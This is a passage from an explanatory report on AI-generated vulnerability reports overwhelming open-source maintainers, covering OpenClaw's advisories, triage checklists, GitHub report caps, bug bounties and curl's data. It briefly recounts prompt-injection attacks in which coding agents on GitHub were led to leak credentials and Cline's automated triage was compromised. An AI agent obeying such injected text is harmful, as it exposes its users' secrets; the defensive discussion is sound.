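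The number of published OpenClaw flaws depends on the database. In early May, flyingpenguin found 113 OpenClaw entries in GitHub's central Advisory Database and 413 CVE records in a snapshot of the official catalogue, while a public counter showed 433. By then, OpenClaw had published at least 535 advisories in its own repository. VulnCheck had assigned 376 of the 413 CVE numbers, so the CVE total partly reflects one company's decision to assign numbers to advisories that lacked them.

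A published advisory may also matter to very few people. Fifty of the 446 that Zhang and colleagues studied were rated low, and even a high-severity flaw can affect only a rare setup. In his talk, Steinberger discussed a maximum-severity flaw that let a device with limited permissions gain more. He argued that hardly anyone used such devices, because most people have either full access to the gateway or none. His point is fair, but the flaw was in his own software, and the few people who did rely on limited permissions needed the warning.

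### An insecure project or a well-inspected one?

flyingpenguin divides 433 CVE records by the 164 days since OpenClaw's first release, gets about 2.6 a day, and asks whether any software has ever been this bad. The better part of its case is about the kind of flaw. Flaws from February, such as missing login checks on local services, generally stopped appearing after a fix. By April, most were authorization errors, and similar ones kept returning as OpenClaw added messaging platforms, because developers wrote the checks for each platform by hand. Suwansathit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in more measured terms. They found that OpenClaw enforced trust separately in each layer, and often at each point in the code, when it needed a unified policy.

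Steinberger answers that OpenClaw is the most closely watched agent project in the world and became safer quickly because its code is open. Fort's comparison with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gives this some support. AISLE found flaws in both projects, but experts had been reviewing OpenSSL's code for decades, while OpenClaw was a few months old and hardly anyone had audited it. The first serious inspection of new code usually finds many flaws at once, and a project with no advisories may not have been inspected.

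OpenClaw's maintainers accepted more than 500 of the reported flaws, many in the controls that decide who may use the agent. Heavy scrutiny explains why people found the flaws so quickly, but the flaws already existed, so it would be wrong to treat the advisories as mainly a product of publicity. Having more advisories is a fair reason to rank OpenClaw below another agent only if researchers searched both with similar effort.

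Changes in severity are more informative than the total. In Fort's table, nearly two-thirds of the credits were for flaws rated high or critical. Among the 446 advisories up to mid-May, the share was about one-third. In the Trail of Bits audit, which OpenClaw completed by September, two of 24 flaws were rated high or critical. Different people found and rated these flaws, and the maintainers may have become stricter about severity, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, professional auditors with AI tools would probably have found more high or critical flaws if many were still easy to find. But the permission faults they did find show that OpenClaw's handling of authorization was still weak.

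### Other projects and the Linux Foundation survey

Much less data is available for other agent projects. On January 20, 2026, a developer of the coding agent OpenCode, who posts as dax, complained that someone had opened seven security advisories that day. In the post, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, he wrote that all seven were clearly AI-generated, that none made sense for the project, and that they got in the way of responding to valid reports. One day's count doesn't establish OpenCode's usual rate, but it shows that one person can send a project more reports in a day than Robinson's popular project used to get in two weeks.

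MyClaw, a newsletter about OpenClaw, reports that Pi, the agent framework OpenClaw is built on, was getting 30 to 50 AI-generated GitHub issues a day. GitHub issues are public bug reports or requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the number of private security reports OpenClaw receives, though the same people may have to read both.

The broadest evidence comes from a survey of open-source projects in general, released on October 20, 2026 and summarized in the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. Respondents estimated that 25% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) they receive are low-quality "AI slop", meaning machine-written work that looks plausible but is wrong or empty. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%.

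Contributions have increased since generative AI became common, according to 59% of all maintainers and 69% of those in large projects. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) lists burnout as the top concern for maintainers of large projects, at 63%, just ahead of the quality of contributions at 60%. Of these maintainers, 64% also said reviews take longer. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter attributes the longer reviews to submissions that look clean at first but lack proper testing or an understanding of the project's design. However, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, and respondents estimated that it cuts the time they spend writing code by about half.

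Only 111 of the survey's 234 respondents answered the question about slop. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters, social media, and partners including Red Hat, which sponsored the work. People with strong feelings about AI contributions may have been more likely to take part. The 25% figure is also an average of respondents' impressions, since nobody counted the pull requests.

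That 25% and OpenClaw's 57% measure different things, so they don't show that security reports are twice as bad. "Slop" describes how someone produced a contribution and how poor it is, while "invalid" describes the maintainers' decision. A careful researcher can write an invalid report by misunderstanding the trust model, and an AI system can write a valid one, as AISLE's did. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, had complained of slop in 2025, but by April 2026 it was getting many good AI-assisted reports, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

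Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number began to rise in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, five months before the Linux Foundation released its survey. The later decline may mean that fewer arrived, or that tired maintainers stopped labeling them. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases. Maintainers usually closed the flagged requests within three days and mostly gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from a failed build, which anyone can check, to a feeling that the work looked AI-generated.

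## How do maintainers filter the reports?

OpenClaw's maintainers first filter reports with a checklist. Their security policy lists what a report should contain for the fastest triage, and they warn that they may close incomplete reports. They want vetted reports from researchers who understand the issues because they receive so many AI-generated scanner findings. Five of the requirements apply to nearly every report.

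| Requirement | Reports it removes | Honest reporters it might turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file, function and lines in current code | Claims about code that doesn't exist or has changed | A user who saw the harm but can't read the code |
| The version tested | Flaws that the project has already fixed | Someone whose employer runs an older release |
| A working proof of concept against the latest code or release | Theories and raw scanner output | Someone who found the flaw by reading code, or whose attack works only some of the time |
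| Impact on a documented trust boundary | Complaints that the agent did what its settings allow | A user whose default installation had no boundary to cross |
| An explanation of why the report is in scope | Reports from people who haven't read the policy | Someone who thinks the policy itself is wrong |

Anyone who reports a leaked credential to OpenClaw has to prove that the credential belongs to the project or gives access to systems the project runs. Reporters also have to state that their attack doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing one gateway, a setup the project doesn't support.

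The proof of concept is probably the most useful item in a report because it is the hardest to fake. A language model can write a convincing file path, impact statement and scope check for a flaw that doesn't exist, but a proof of concept has to work. The maintainer still has to run it, so requiring one reduces the number of reports more than the work on each.

Under the policy, reporters should also include a severity assessment and advice on a fix. The maintainers of Django, a framework for building websites, ask reporters to leave out severity assessments, CVSS scores and long background sections. The blog post *not a security issue* (2026) calls that list a fairly direct description of what a language model writes by default. Most of the OpenClaw reports marked critical turned out to be invalid, which supports Django's approach.

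### Known false positives and duplicates

OpenClaw's policy also lists nine kinds of report that maintainers usually close without changing any code. The first is prompt injection without a boundary bypass. Some others concern features that work as intended. For example, OpenClaw's terminal interface lets its user run shell commands, which some reporters present as remote injection. Other reporters object that an approved user can export a session to any folder on the machine, which the project allows.

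Several entries look like the output of a website scanner. One covers a gateway that only its own machine can reach and that lacks HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections. Another covers Slack signature checks that OpenClaw already performs. The last entry covers scanner claims that refer to nonexistent files or lack a working demonstration.

The list lets a maintainer close a report quickly and point to the reason, but a hurried maintainer may close a valid report because it resembles an invalid one. For example, someone who found a way for a malicious web page to reach OpenClaw, as OX Security did with GPT Researcher, would need to say at the start that the attacker is an outsider. Otherwise, the maintainer might mistake the report for another complaint about a local feature.

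OpenClaw asks reporters to search existing advisories for duplicates and name any that may overlap. Maintainers may close later or weaker duplicates in favor of the earliest high-quality report, so the first person to report a flaw could have their report closed in favor of a later one that describes it better. Reporters who follow the rule can still send a duplicate, because the search finds only published advisories, not the private reports that maintainers are working on.

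In a remark quoted in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), Linux creator Linus Torvalds argues that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on private lists worsens duplication because reporters can't see each other's reports. He is right about the duplicates, but publishing every such finding would reveal real vulnerabilities to attackers before a fix existed.

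A maintainer can also mistake a new flaw for a duplicate. For example, reports about the same error in two of OpenClaw's messaging adapters might look almost identical but require separate fixes.

OpenClaw's published figures show little evidence that the checklist and lists improved the reports. The share of reports that maintainers published stayed at 41% through April, although they had greatly expanded the policy in February. This is a rough measure, because it doesn't count people who read the policy and decided not to file. Only a retest of the closed reports could show whether the filters discard real flaws, and nobody has published one.

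### Limits on who can submit

Some projects limit submissions before anyone reads them. The agent framework Pi, for example, began closing new issues automatically after a flood of machine-written ones. This takes no effort per issue because it doesn't depend on what the reporter wrote, but it also means that a user's carefully documented crash report goes unread unless a maintainer later looks through the closed issues. Pi's measure applies to public issues, so it doesn't show what would happen if a project closed private security reports in the same way.

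GitHub introduced a milder limit for private reports in October 2026. It caps how many new reports one account can file in a day, both to a single repository and across the site (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*). GitHub hasn't published the numbers, so reporters discover the cap by reaching it. They can still comment on reports they have already filed, so investigations can continue. Administrators can also set their own daily limit and exempt reporters they trust. These controls are available on GitHub's free plan, so volunteer projects can use them.

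A cap on reports per account would help most against people like the one who opened seven advisories on OpenCode in one day. It would help less against OpenClaw's flow of about 12 a day if many people each sent one or two. Axios reports that some projects now get hundreds of reports at once, and a cap would spread such a batch over more days if it came from one account. A cap might also delay reports from a company that had found 20 real flaws, unless the maintainers had exempted it.

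The limit that administrators set is riskier. If it counts everyone's reports together, a few accounts filing careless reports could use up the day's allowance and block someone trying to report an urgent flaw. Exempting known researchers reduces that risk but puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Vaughan-Nichols points out that the new measure reduces the number of reports without checking whether they are valid, and he expects it to annoy serious researchers who use AI more than it deters bots.

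The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from September 17 to October 6, 2026, and the web framework Express joined the pause. According to Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, the team watched for emergencies and none came. Reports arrived at slightly below the usual rate. The pause therefore gave volunteers a rest but removed little of the work, and three weeks without an emergency is too short a trial to show that pausing is safe. The CNA still published 34 CVE records that September, its highest monthly total so far.

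### AI-assisted triage

Maintainers also use AI to review AI-written reports. OpenClaw has an AI triage tool called ClawSweeper and written instructions for an agent that reviews its security advisories. According to the instructions, the agent reads the report, inspects the code it refers to, checks which released versions contain the flaw, and searches for earlier advisories about it. It then recommends closing the report, keeping it open, or keeping it open with a narrower claim.

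The agent considers the trust model first. If the attack requires access that OpenClaw already trusts, or the policy excludes that kind of report, the agent has a reason to close the report. Next, it checks whether the bug is in the latest release or the developers fixed it before anyone could install it. After those checks, it examines whether the attack gets past a real boundary.

This order saves effort because reading a policy takes less work than reproducing an attack, but a mistake in the policy affects every decision the triage agent makes. For instance, a report about hostile text in an agent's memory files would probably fail at the first step, because OpenClaw treats those files as trusted. The triage agent might never check how a stranger's text got into them.

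OpenClaw's *Incident response* page describes a similar sequence for the project as a whole. The team confirms the affected component and version, and the impact on a trust boundary, then classifies the report as a security issue or as hardening work that needs no advisory. The maintainers still read the reports themselves, as Steinberger said in his April talk.

Matteo Collina, a maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has described his procedure in more detail in his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland. Node.js isn't agent tooling, but its maintainers also get large numbers of reports. Collina writes that he has 20 to 40 a week to triage, almost all written by AI, along with several duplicates. He works on a virtual machine with a coding agent, often Pi with an extension that fetches the report from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports.

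Collina repeatedly challenges the agent's conclusions until it can write a long explanation of why the behavior falls outside the threat model (a description of which attackers the software should withstand). Much less often, the agent convinces him that the flaw is real. The long explanations are usually for another AI, since often no person seems to be reading them. He says reporters, and increasingly their AIs, escalate if he doesn't engage.

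Collina decides when the argument is good enough. He has raised the standard of proof because in the past he accepted reports that he should have rejected. He now prefers to push back too hard, even at a higher risk of rejecting a real flaw. He gives no figures for how often either mistake happens or how much time the agent saves him.

He also pays much more attention once he realizes that a report comes from a person. This is a sensible use of scarce time, because a person can answer questions and learn from the reply. But whether a person or an AI wrote a report is an imperfect guide to its quality. AISLE's automated system found OpenClaw flaws that the maintainers accepted, and a reporter with weak English might use AI to describe a flaw they found themselves.

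Node.js contributors have discussed a more modest use of automation. At a meeting in Bologna on October 1, Rafael Gonzaga led a session on keeping a lasting history of each case and giving tools read-only access to HackerOne, so that triagers would no longer have to reconstruct the background of every report. Gascón writes that people would still make every decision. Read-only access would also limit the damage if a report contained a prompt injection aimed at the tool reading it, the kind of attack that compromised Cline's automated issue triage.

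### GitHub's private reporting tools

In practice, only a repository's administrators can see a private report, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security. In March 2026, Steinberger complained about this restriction and about the limited interface GitHub gives other software for reading and changing advisories. A project with dozens of willing helpers could share the work only by giving them much broader permissions.

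GitHub has since changed the permissions, but only for some customers. Previously, an organization had to make a helper an administrator or a security manager, who can see advisories across the whole organization. GitHub's *Security advisory permissions are now generally available* (2026) announced four narrower permissions on November 20, for viewing advisories, editing them, accepting or closing private reports, and publishing advisories and requesting CVE numbers. An owner can grant them for a single repository, so one volunteer could sort incoming reports while another prepares the advisories.

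The new permissions are available only to organizations on a plan that supports custom repository roles, such as GitHub Enterprise Cloud. A volunteer project on a free plan probably can't use them, though it may need them most. Even with these permissions, an administrator or security manager still has to merge the fix from the private copy of the code.

The November change didn't address the API. OpenClaw's policy warns its maintainers that if a request to update an advisory omits a version header, GitHub may report success without saving some fields, notably the CVSS score. A script that relies on that response could leave an advisory without a severity rating.

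Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, reported on November 30 that more projects are opening private reporting channels and that researchers are using them at record scale. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* describes work by GitHub's Security Lab to improve private reporting and the handling of advisories.

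### Checking findings before anyone sends them

A company that runs an AI scanner can check the results before it contacts maintainers. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, piloted this with Codename MDASH, a Microsoft system in which AI agents look for vulnerabilities. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects.

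Two of the six projects, AutoGPT and FastMCP, are agent tooling. The others are the web server Caddy, Express, the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model did the first scan and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix to suggest. The manual checks took an average of about two days per project.

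By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), and 14 of the fixes were in a released version. Maintainers may have rejected some of the other 44, but some may still have been waiting for attention, so the final share of reports that lead to a fix may be much higher.

The pilot is the clearest evidence that a filter can save maintainers time. An ImageMagick maintainer told the organizers that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, even 1,000 unfiltered findings would have taken at least 500 hours to read, while 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours. People paid by Microsoft did the filtering instead. Their two days come to about an hour of work per report sent if one researcher checked each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven took part full-time.

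The published results don't count the real flaws among the findings that the team discarded, so it is unclear whether 99 was close to the true number. The companies also had an interest in the result. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) shows that a small group of customers was already testing MDASH in May. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on the maintainers' limited time, so the suggested fixes may have mattered as much as the filtering.

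Not every maintainer wants this kind of filter. Anthropic, which also reports flaws its models find, has some of them independently checked before it sends them. It sends others directly, sometimes because maintainers have asked for the unsorted findings. A team with enough people may prefer to judge the findings itself, especially if outsiders don't know its trust model well. Anthropic also warns that maintainers can mislabel findings as true or false, and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

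Written policies can filter findings at this stage too, at no cost to the company that sends them. *not a security issue* describes running two or so AI-assisted scanners on curl. The scanners read curl's policy, which lists 16 kinds of problem that don't count as vulnerabilities, and applied it to their own results. One scanner found a way to crash curl and proved it with a 150,000-line configuration file. It then filed the crash as an ordinary bug, because an attacker would first have to get the user to run curl with that file.

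The author found less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy. This evidence is encouraging but informal, because the post gives no counts and doesn't compare the same code with and without the policy. The author credits the reasons curl's developers gave for each exclusion, which help a reader or a program apply the rule to cases the list doesn't mention. A vague rule that crashes are out of scope would have helped much less. The author concedes that no policy will stop people who paste invented flaws into a form without reading anything.

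Mistakes in such a policy can also go unnoticed. If a badly written exclusion causes a scanner to drop a finding, the maintainers may never learn that the flaw exists. When a maintainer wrongly closes a report, the reporter can object, and the report at least remains on record.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a working group that collects triage practices. It also publishes SECURITY-INSIGHTS, a machine-readable format in which projects can list what is in and out of scope, although *not a security issue* says its author hasn't seen a scanner that uses those lists. *not a security issue* recommends a self-assessment template from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts many cloud software projects, as a starting point for a threat model. ITPro quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that grants alone won't solve the problem and that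 OpenSSF can help overworked maintainers with triage.

A proposal at Eclipse, another open-source foundation, would have reporters also submit the prompt and context they gave the AI. A maintainer could then see whether the AI had read the project's policy, or whether someone had simply told it to find a critical flaw. But the extra material would take time to read, and a dishonest reporter could edit it.

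### Fixes written with AI

Maintainers also use AI to fix flaws described in reports that pass the filters. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens, using all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by September 23, 2026. OpenClaw accounted for 629, more than any other project. The researchers searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for code changes with signs of a coding agent, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author, and kept only the changes that an advisory cited.

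This produced 498 advisories. The researchers checked them by hand and removed 29 in which the agent Devin had been confused with one of two people of that name. Of the 469 that remained, 448 cited a change that credited an AI tool, and Claude appeared in 306 of those. For the other 21, the only sign of AI was that the cited change also added an instruction or settings file for an agent, which doesn't prove that an agent wrote the fix.

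The share of advisories with such signs rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% each month from July to September. The true share is probably higher, since developers don't always credit an AI tool and some ways of merging code delete the credit. These flaws were about as severe as others published in the same months, with 53% rated high or critical compared with 50% of the others.

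The study measures how long GitHub took to review an advisory after publication, not whether AI saved the maintainers time or whether the fixes worked. Advisories with signs of AI took an average of 22 days, compared with 19 for others from the same months, and the difference could be due to chance. The 22-day average is lower than the 35-day average for July 2022 to August 2025, but more than half of that improvement arose because most advisories now come from GitHub repositories and fewer arrive through the National Vulnerability Database, where some used to wait almost a year.

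The typical wait for GitHub's review has grown longer. For advisories that came from a GitHub repository, the median wait was once about ten hours. In recent months, it was 6.0 days for ordinary advisories and 7.4 days for those with signs of AI. Segal and colleagues found that GitHub reviewed advisories almost as soon as they appeared until about April 2026, then fell increasingly behind from May. It worked through them in bursts, roughly in order of publication. Because GitHub's automatic alerts depend on that review, users may now wait days for a warning about a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed and published.

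## What do bug bounties pay for, and does paying help?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find security flaws and report them privately. OpenClaw doesn't have one. In its security policy from early 2026, the project called itself "a labor of love" with no budget for paid reports, and said the best way to help was to send code changes (OpenClaw, 2026). It still received about 12 reports a day, most of them invalid.

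Some companies pay for reports of flaws in AI software, but two programs that covered open-source code cut back in 2026. The bug bounty platform Huntr closed its program for flaws in other people's open-source AI projects, and Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its own open-source software.

| Program | What it covers | Evidence required | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
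| OpenClaw | The project's own code | Working proof of concept | None | No bounty |
| Google open source | Google's public repositories | Proof of concept against a recent build | $101 to $7,500 for product flaws, up to $31,337 for supply-chain flaws | No new product flaws since October 1, 2026 |
| Google AI | Google's own AI products | Verifiable exploit | Up to $30,000 | Opened in October 2025 |
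| Anthropic | Anthropic's systems and code | Working proof of concept | $100 if only the documentation changes, other amounts not fixed in the terms | Open under terms of May 7, 2026 |
| Huntr | Listed open-source AI projects | Proof of concept with real-world impact | Bounties for the finder and the fixer | No new reports since June 30, 2026 |

### How the terms treat prompt injection

As of September 2025, Google's bug bounty rules for open-source software didn't mention prompt injection. They treated bad defaults and insecure examples in documentation as flaws, which was more generous than OpenClaw's policy. But they generally excluded flaws whose root cause was how someone else's software used Google's code. Under these rules, Google would probably not pay for a report about a developer's web form that passed strangers' commands to a Google library. MCP's maintainers similarly left such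 cases to application developers.

Google's AI program covers products such as Search, Gemini and Workspace. It followed an older program that had paid over $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Particle News' *google launches dedicated ai bug bounty with rewards up to 30000* lists base rewards of up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" and $15,000 for theft of sensitive data. Indirect prompt injection qualifies if it causes real harm, for example by unlocking someone's front door through Google Home, but jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own content rules) don't.

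OpenClaw would probably close a report like that one, because an assistant with permission to unlock the door bypasses no control by unlocking it. Google can use a broader rule because it makes both the model and the product, so it can retrain the model or restrict what the product does.

Anthropic's HackerOne terms also exclude jailbreaks, which go to a separate email address. The terms don't mention prompt injection, so a report presumably has to show a flaw in Anthropic's code or systems. The program covers some public repositories. For example, the security policy for Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub's automation, directs reporters to the bounty.

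In its notes, Anthropic holds users responsible if they let its coding agent, Claude Code, edit files without asking and other software on the machine then runs an edited file. It also warned that it would probably close new reports about getting around the agent's permission prompt as duplicates, because it was working on a broader fix. It pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

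Google and Anthropic judge reports about their own software. Google's open-source rules and Anthropic's terms don't guarantee a CVE number, and users may not hear about a flaw even when the company pays for the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal credentials from three agents that work on GitHub. Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100 in November 2025. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first told him it couldn't reproduce the problem, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

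Anthropic's May 2026 terms set a payment of $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change. Anthropic had responded to Guan by updating its documentation, so the amount Guan received may reflect the remedy rather than the severity of the flaw. The terms also ask researchers not to tell anyone about a flaw until Anthropic agrees in writing, which makes it harder for them to get a CVE number elsewhere.

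### When someone else pays the reporter

In a third-party bounty program, one party pays for a report and another checks it. Under Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, a researcher filed a private report and Huntr invited the project's maintainer to judge it. If the maintainer confirmed the flaw, Huntr paid the researcher and arranged a CVE number where one applied. It also paid whoever fixed the flaw, normally the maintainer.

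If a maintainer didn't respond to a report, Huntr would judge it within 45 days, and by default it published reports after 90 days. It usually respected a maintainer's decision not to issue a CVE, but it could overrule that decision if the flaw put many users at serious risk. Maintainers on Huntr couldn't lower the rewards or narrow the scope when bad reports piled up, as a project that runs its own bounty can.

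Huntr screened out some weak claims. It usually treated command injection in a locally installed library as merely informative, unless people commonly used the library in remotely accessible applications. OX Security's complaint about the MCP SDKs might have met that exception.

In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) asked maintainers what this arrangement was like. First, 51 maintainers who had confirmed flaws through Huntr listed its benefits and problems, and the features they found helpful or wanted. The researchers sorted the answers into 40 items. Then 90 maintainers, some of whom had used other bounty programs, rated each item's importance. Of these 90, 62 had no security background and 60 worked on projects without sponsorship or public funding. The researchers also interviewed 17 of the original 51.

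The maintainers' biggest complaint was that bounty hunters cared more about money or CVEs than about the software's security. Pressure to review reports quickly came second. The problem the first group named most often, low-quality reports and spam, came only fifth in the ratings.

Each item has a score based on the ratings, and the scores in a category add up to 1. To estimate how often maintainers would consider one problem worse than another, the researchers divide the first problem's score by the sum of both scores. Hunters' motives scored 0.141 and low-quality reports scored 0.094, so maintainers would be expected to consider hunters' motives the worse problem about 60% of the time.

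Ten of the 17 interviewees blamed bad reports on the pursuit of bounties and CVEs, and 11 had received reports with exaggerated severity. One said people would "just check off all the maximums" to see whether they could get away with it. Another had to credit the first report of a flaw even though a later one was much better. A third worried that bounty hunters now expected payment even for flaws they reported by email.

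Of ten benefits of bug bounties, maintainers valued private disclosure most, followed by having more people look at the project. Having an outsider pay the bounties ranked seventh. Some interviewees said hunters had found flaws up to ten years old. Ayala and colleagues recruited mainly people who had fixed a flaw reported through Huntr, so maintainers who received only bad reports or ignored the platform are largely missing from the sample. The study dates from early 2024, before AI tools produced as many reports as they do now.

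The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, later decided to stop accepting reports from Huntr. It had never agreed to take part, but it used to evaluate the reports as a courtesy. Its security team wrote in *huntr.com discontinued* that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports through Apache's own channel, which pays nothing, also involved AI, but the ones from Huntr seemed especially sloppy. Apache told Huntr about its decision and got no reply.

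Huntr then closed the program. It stopped taking open-source reports on June 30, 2026, and locked the rest on July 31. Huntr said a major reason was to relieve maintainers of triage. Reports it hadn't finished by then would stay private and earn no bounty, so a researcher who had found a real flaw but whose report was still in the queue had to report it again elsewhere. A separate program for flaws in model file formats stayed open.

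Huntr now runs contests in which people attack AI agents on systems it controls. Palo Alto Networks, which acquired Huntr in July 2025, wants to use the results to strengthen its own security product. Maintainers don't have to check the contest entries, but they may also miss useful findings. Huntr's *Participation Terms* bar contestants from disclosing their work to others but allow Palo Alto Networks to share it. If a winning attack also worked on an open-source agent, the agent's maintainers might depend on Palo Alto Networks to tell them.

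### Google's pause

Google couldn't keep up with its reports even though it had employees to review them. It first raised the standard of proof. Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* quotes a notice that, for some tiers of project, reporters would need evidence such as a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. Briefly's summary says Google had banned AI-generated reports, but the quoted notice doesn't ban them.

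On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty program. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google continued to process earlier reports and said that its Cloud program might still accept flaws in some repositories that affect Google Cloud products.

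Supply-chain reports remain eligible, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). These reports describe ways to tamper with the code or packages that users download. They were already the best-paid category, and one such flaw can affect everyone who installs the software. Google also pointed researchers to its other bounties and to its Patch Rewards program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. The company has promised an update on the paused part in the first quarter of 2027.

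A flood of bad reports can also drive away good researchers. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complained that organizations now take much longer to review valid findings. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, he said he couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to some programs he had helped for a decade.

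### curl before and after its bounty

The data transfer tool curl isn't agent tooling, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed figures on what happened when a project stopped paying. (He is no relation of this story's other main figure, OpenClaw's Peter Steinberger.)

In 2025, six years into curl's bounty, Stenberg posted a tally under the username bagder. Of 520 reports, curl had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 104 (20%) described ordinary bugs. He had marked only 11 as AI slop. Most of the other 327 were wrong in ways that were common before AI.

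Reports to curl then picked up to three or four a week in the bounty's last months, and the total reached almost 600, according to Stenberg. By the time he announced the end of the bounty in January 2026, curl had received 20 reports that year, including a batch with some real bugs but no vulnerabilities. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), he said the main goal of ending the bounty was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

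curl stopped paying bounties on February 1 and moved from HackerOne to GitHub and email. Those channels worked less well than the maintainers had hoped, so curl returned to HackerOne about a month later, still without paying. Help Net Security reports that by April, Stenberg said slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had passed its 2024 level.

The workload still grew. In the April 11, 2026 issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg put the rate of reports at a little over double that of 2025. Seven had arrived that week, and the team confirmed one. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he was spending hours a day on reports, many of them "really good". By the June 12 email, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

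The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while, and no emergency interrupted it. Reports resumed in August, and by the September 5 email the team had a long queue. Most of the queued reports came from AISLE, the company whose AI system had also found flaws in OpenClaw.

Published curl vulnerabilities are also accumulating faster. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2025) counted 167 in the project's history up to July 2025. The total was 215 when version 8.22.0 came out in early September 2026, an increase of 48 in about 14 months. The next release, six weeks later, fixed another 22.

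### Did ending the payments improve the reports?

Stenberg's figures show that curl didn't need a bounty to keep receiving valid reports. One of the 22 flaws in the October release was among the worst in curl in a long time. An Anthropic employee reported it using the company's OSS Scanner, with a complete demonstration that Stenberg called awesome. But curl is famous enough for AI companies to examine it unpaid, which may not be true of a small agent project. Stenberg had earlier partly credited the bounty for the growing number of reports.

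The fall in slop is much harder to attribute to the end of payments, because AI tools improved in the same months. In slides from October 6, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says the newer tools can, among other things, build demonstrations, write test cases and understand the protocols that curl uses. Someone who sent nonsense in 2025 could have sent a plausible bug report in 2026 with no more effort or skill. The people sending reports had also changed, because companies such as AISLE and Anthropic were now scanning curl for their own reasons. Curl also changed its reporting channel on the day it stopped paying, which makes the first month's reports harder to interpret.

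Other projects offer some comparisons, though all are imperfect. OpenClaw paid nothing and still closed 57% of its reports as invalid, so projects can get bad reports without offering cash rewards. Paid reports about Apache projects were worse than unpaid ones, which suggests that money attracts careless work, but people who follow Apache's documented process are probably more careful to begin with. Google was still offering money in September 2026 and found most automated submissions invalid, while Stenberg described curl's slop rate as low in his slides. Both were dealing with the same generation of AI tools, but Google's program covered many projects, and an "invalid" report isn't necessarily slop.

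Ending payment probably removed some of curl's worst reports, but better tools could have produced much of the improvement on their own. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare projects that ended their bounties with similar projects that kept them over the same months.

Better reports also took more work to judge. Stenberg (2026) reports that a later batch of 45 findings from OSS Scanner contained five vulnerabilities (11%), 36 ordinary bugs, three that weren't bugs and one that was completely wrong. The share of vulnerabilities was below curl's average for 2026. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes, but has to investigate a real bug before deciding that it poses no security risk.

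On October 26, curl began asking reporters to file low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues so that more people could help assess them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below "high" severity. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. The team had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but expected that another CNA would then assign the CVE numbers.

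### Paying for findings or for fixes

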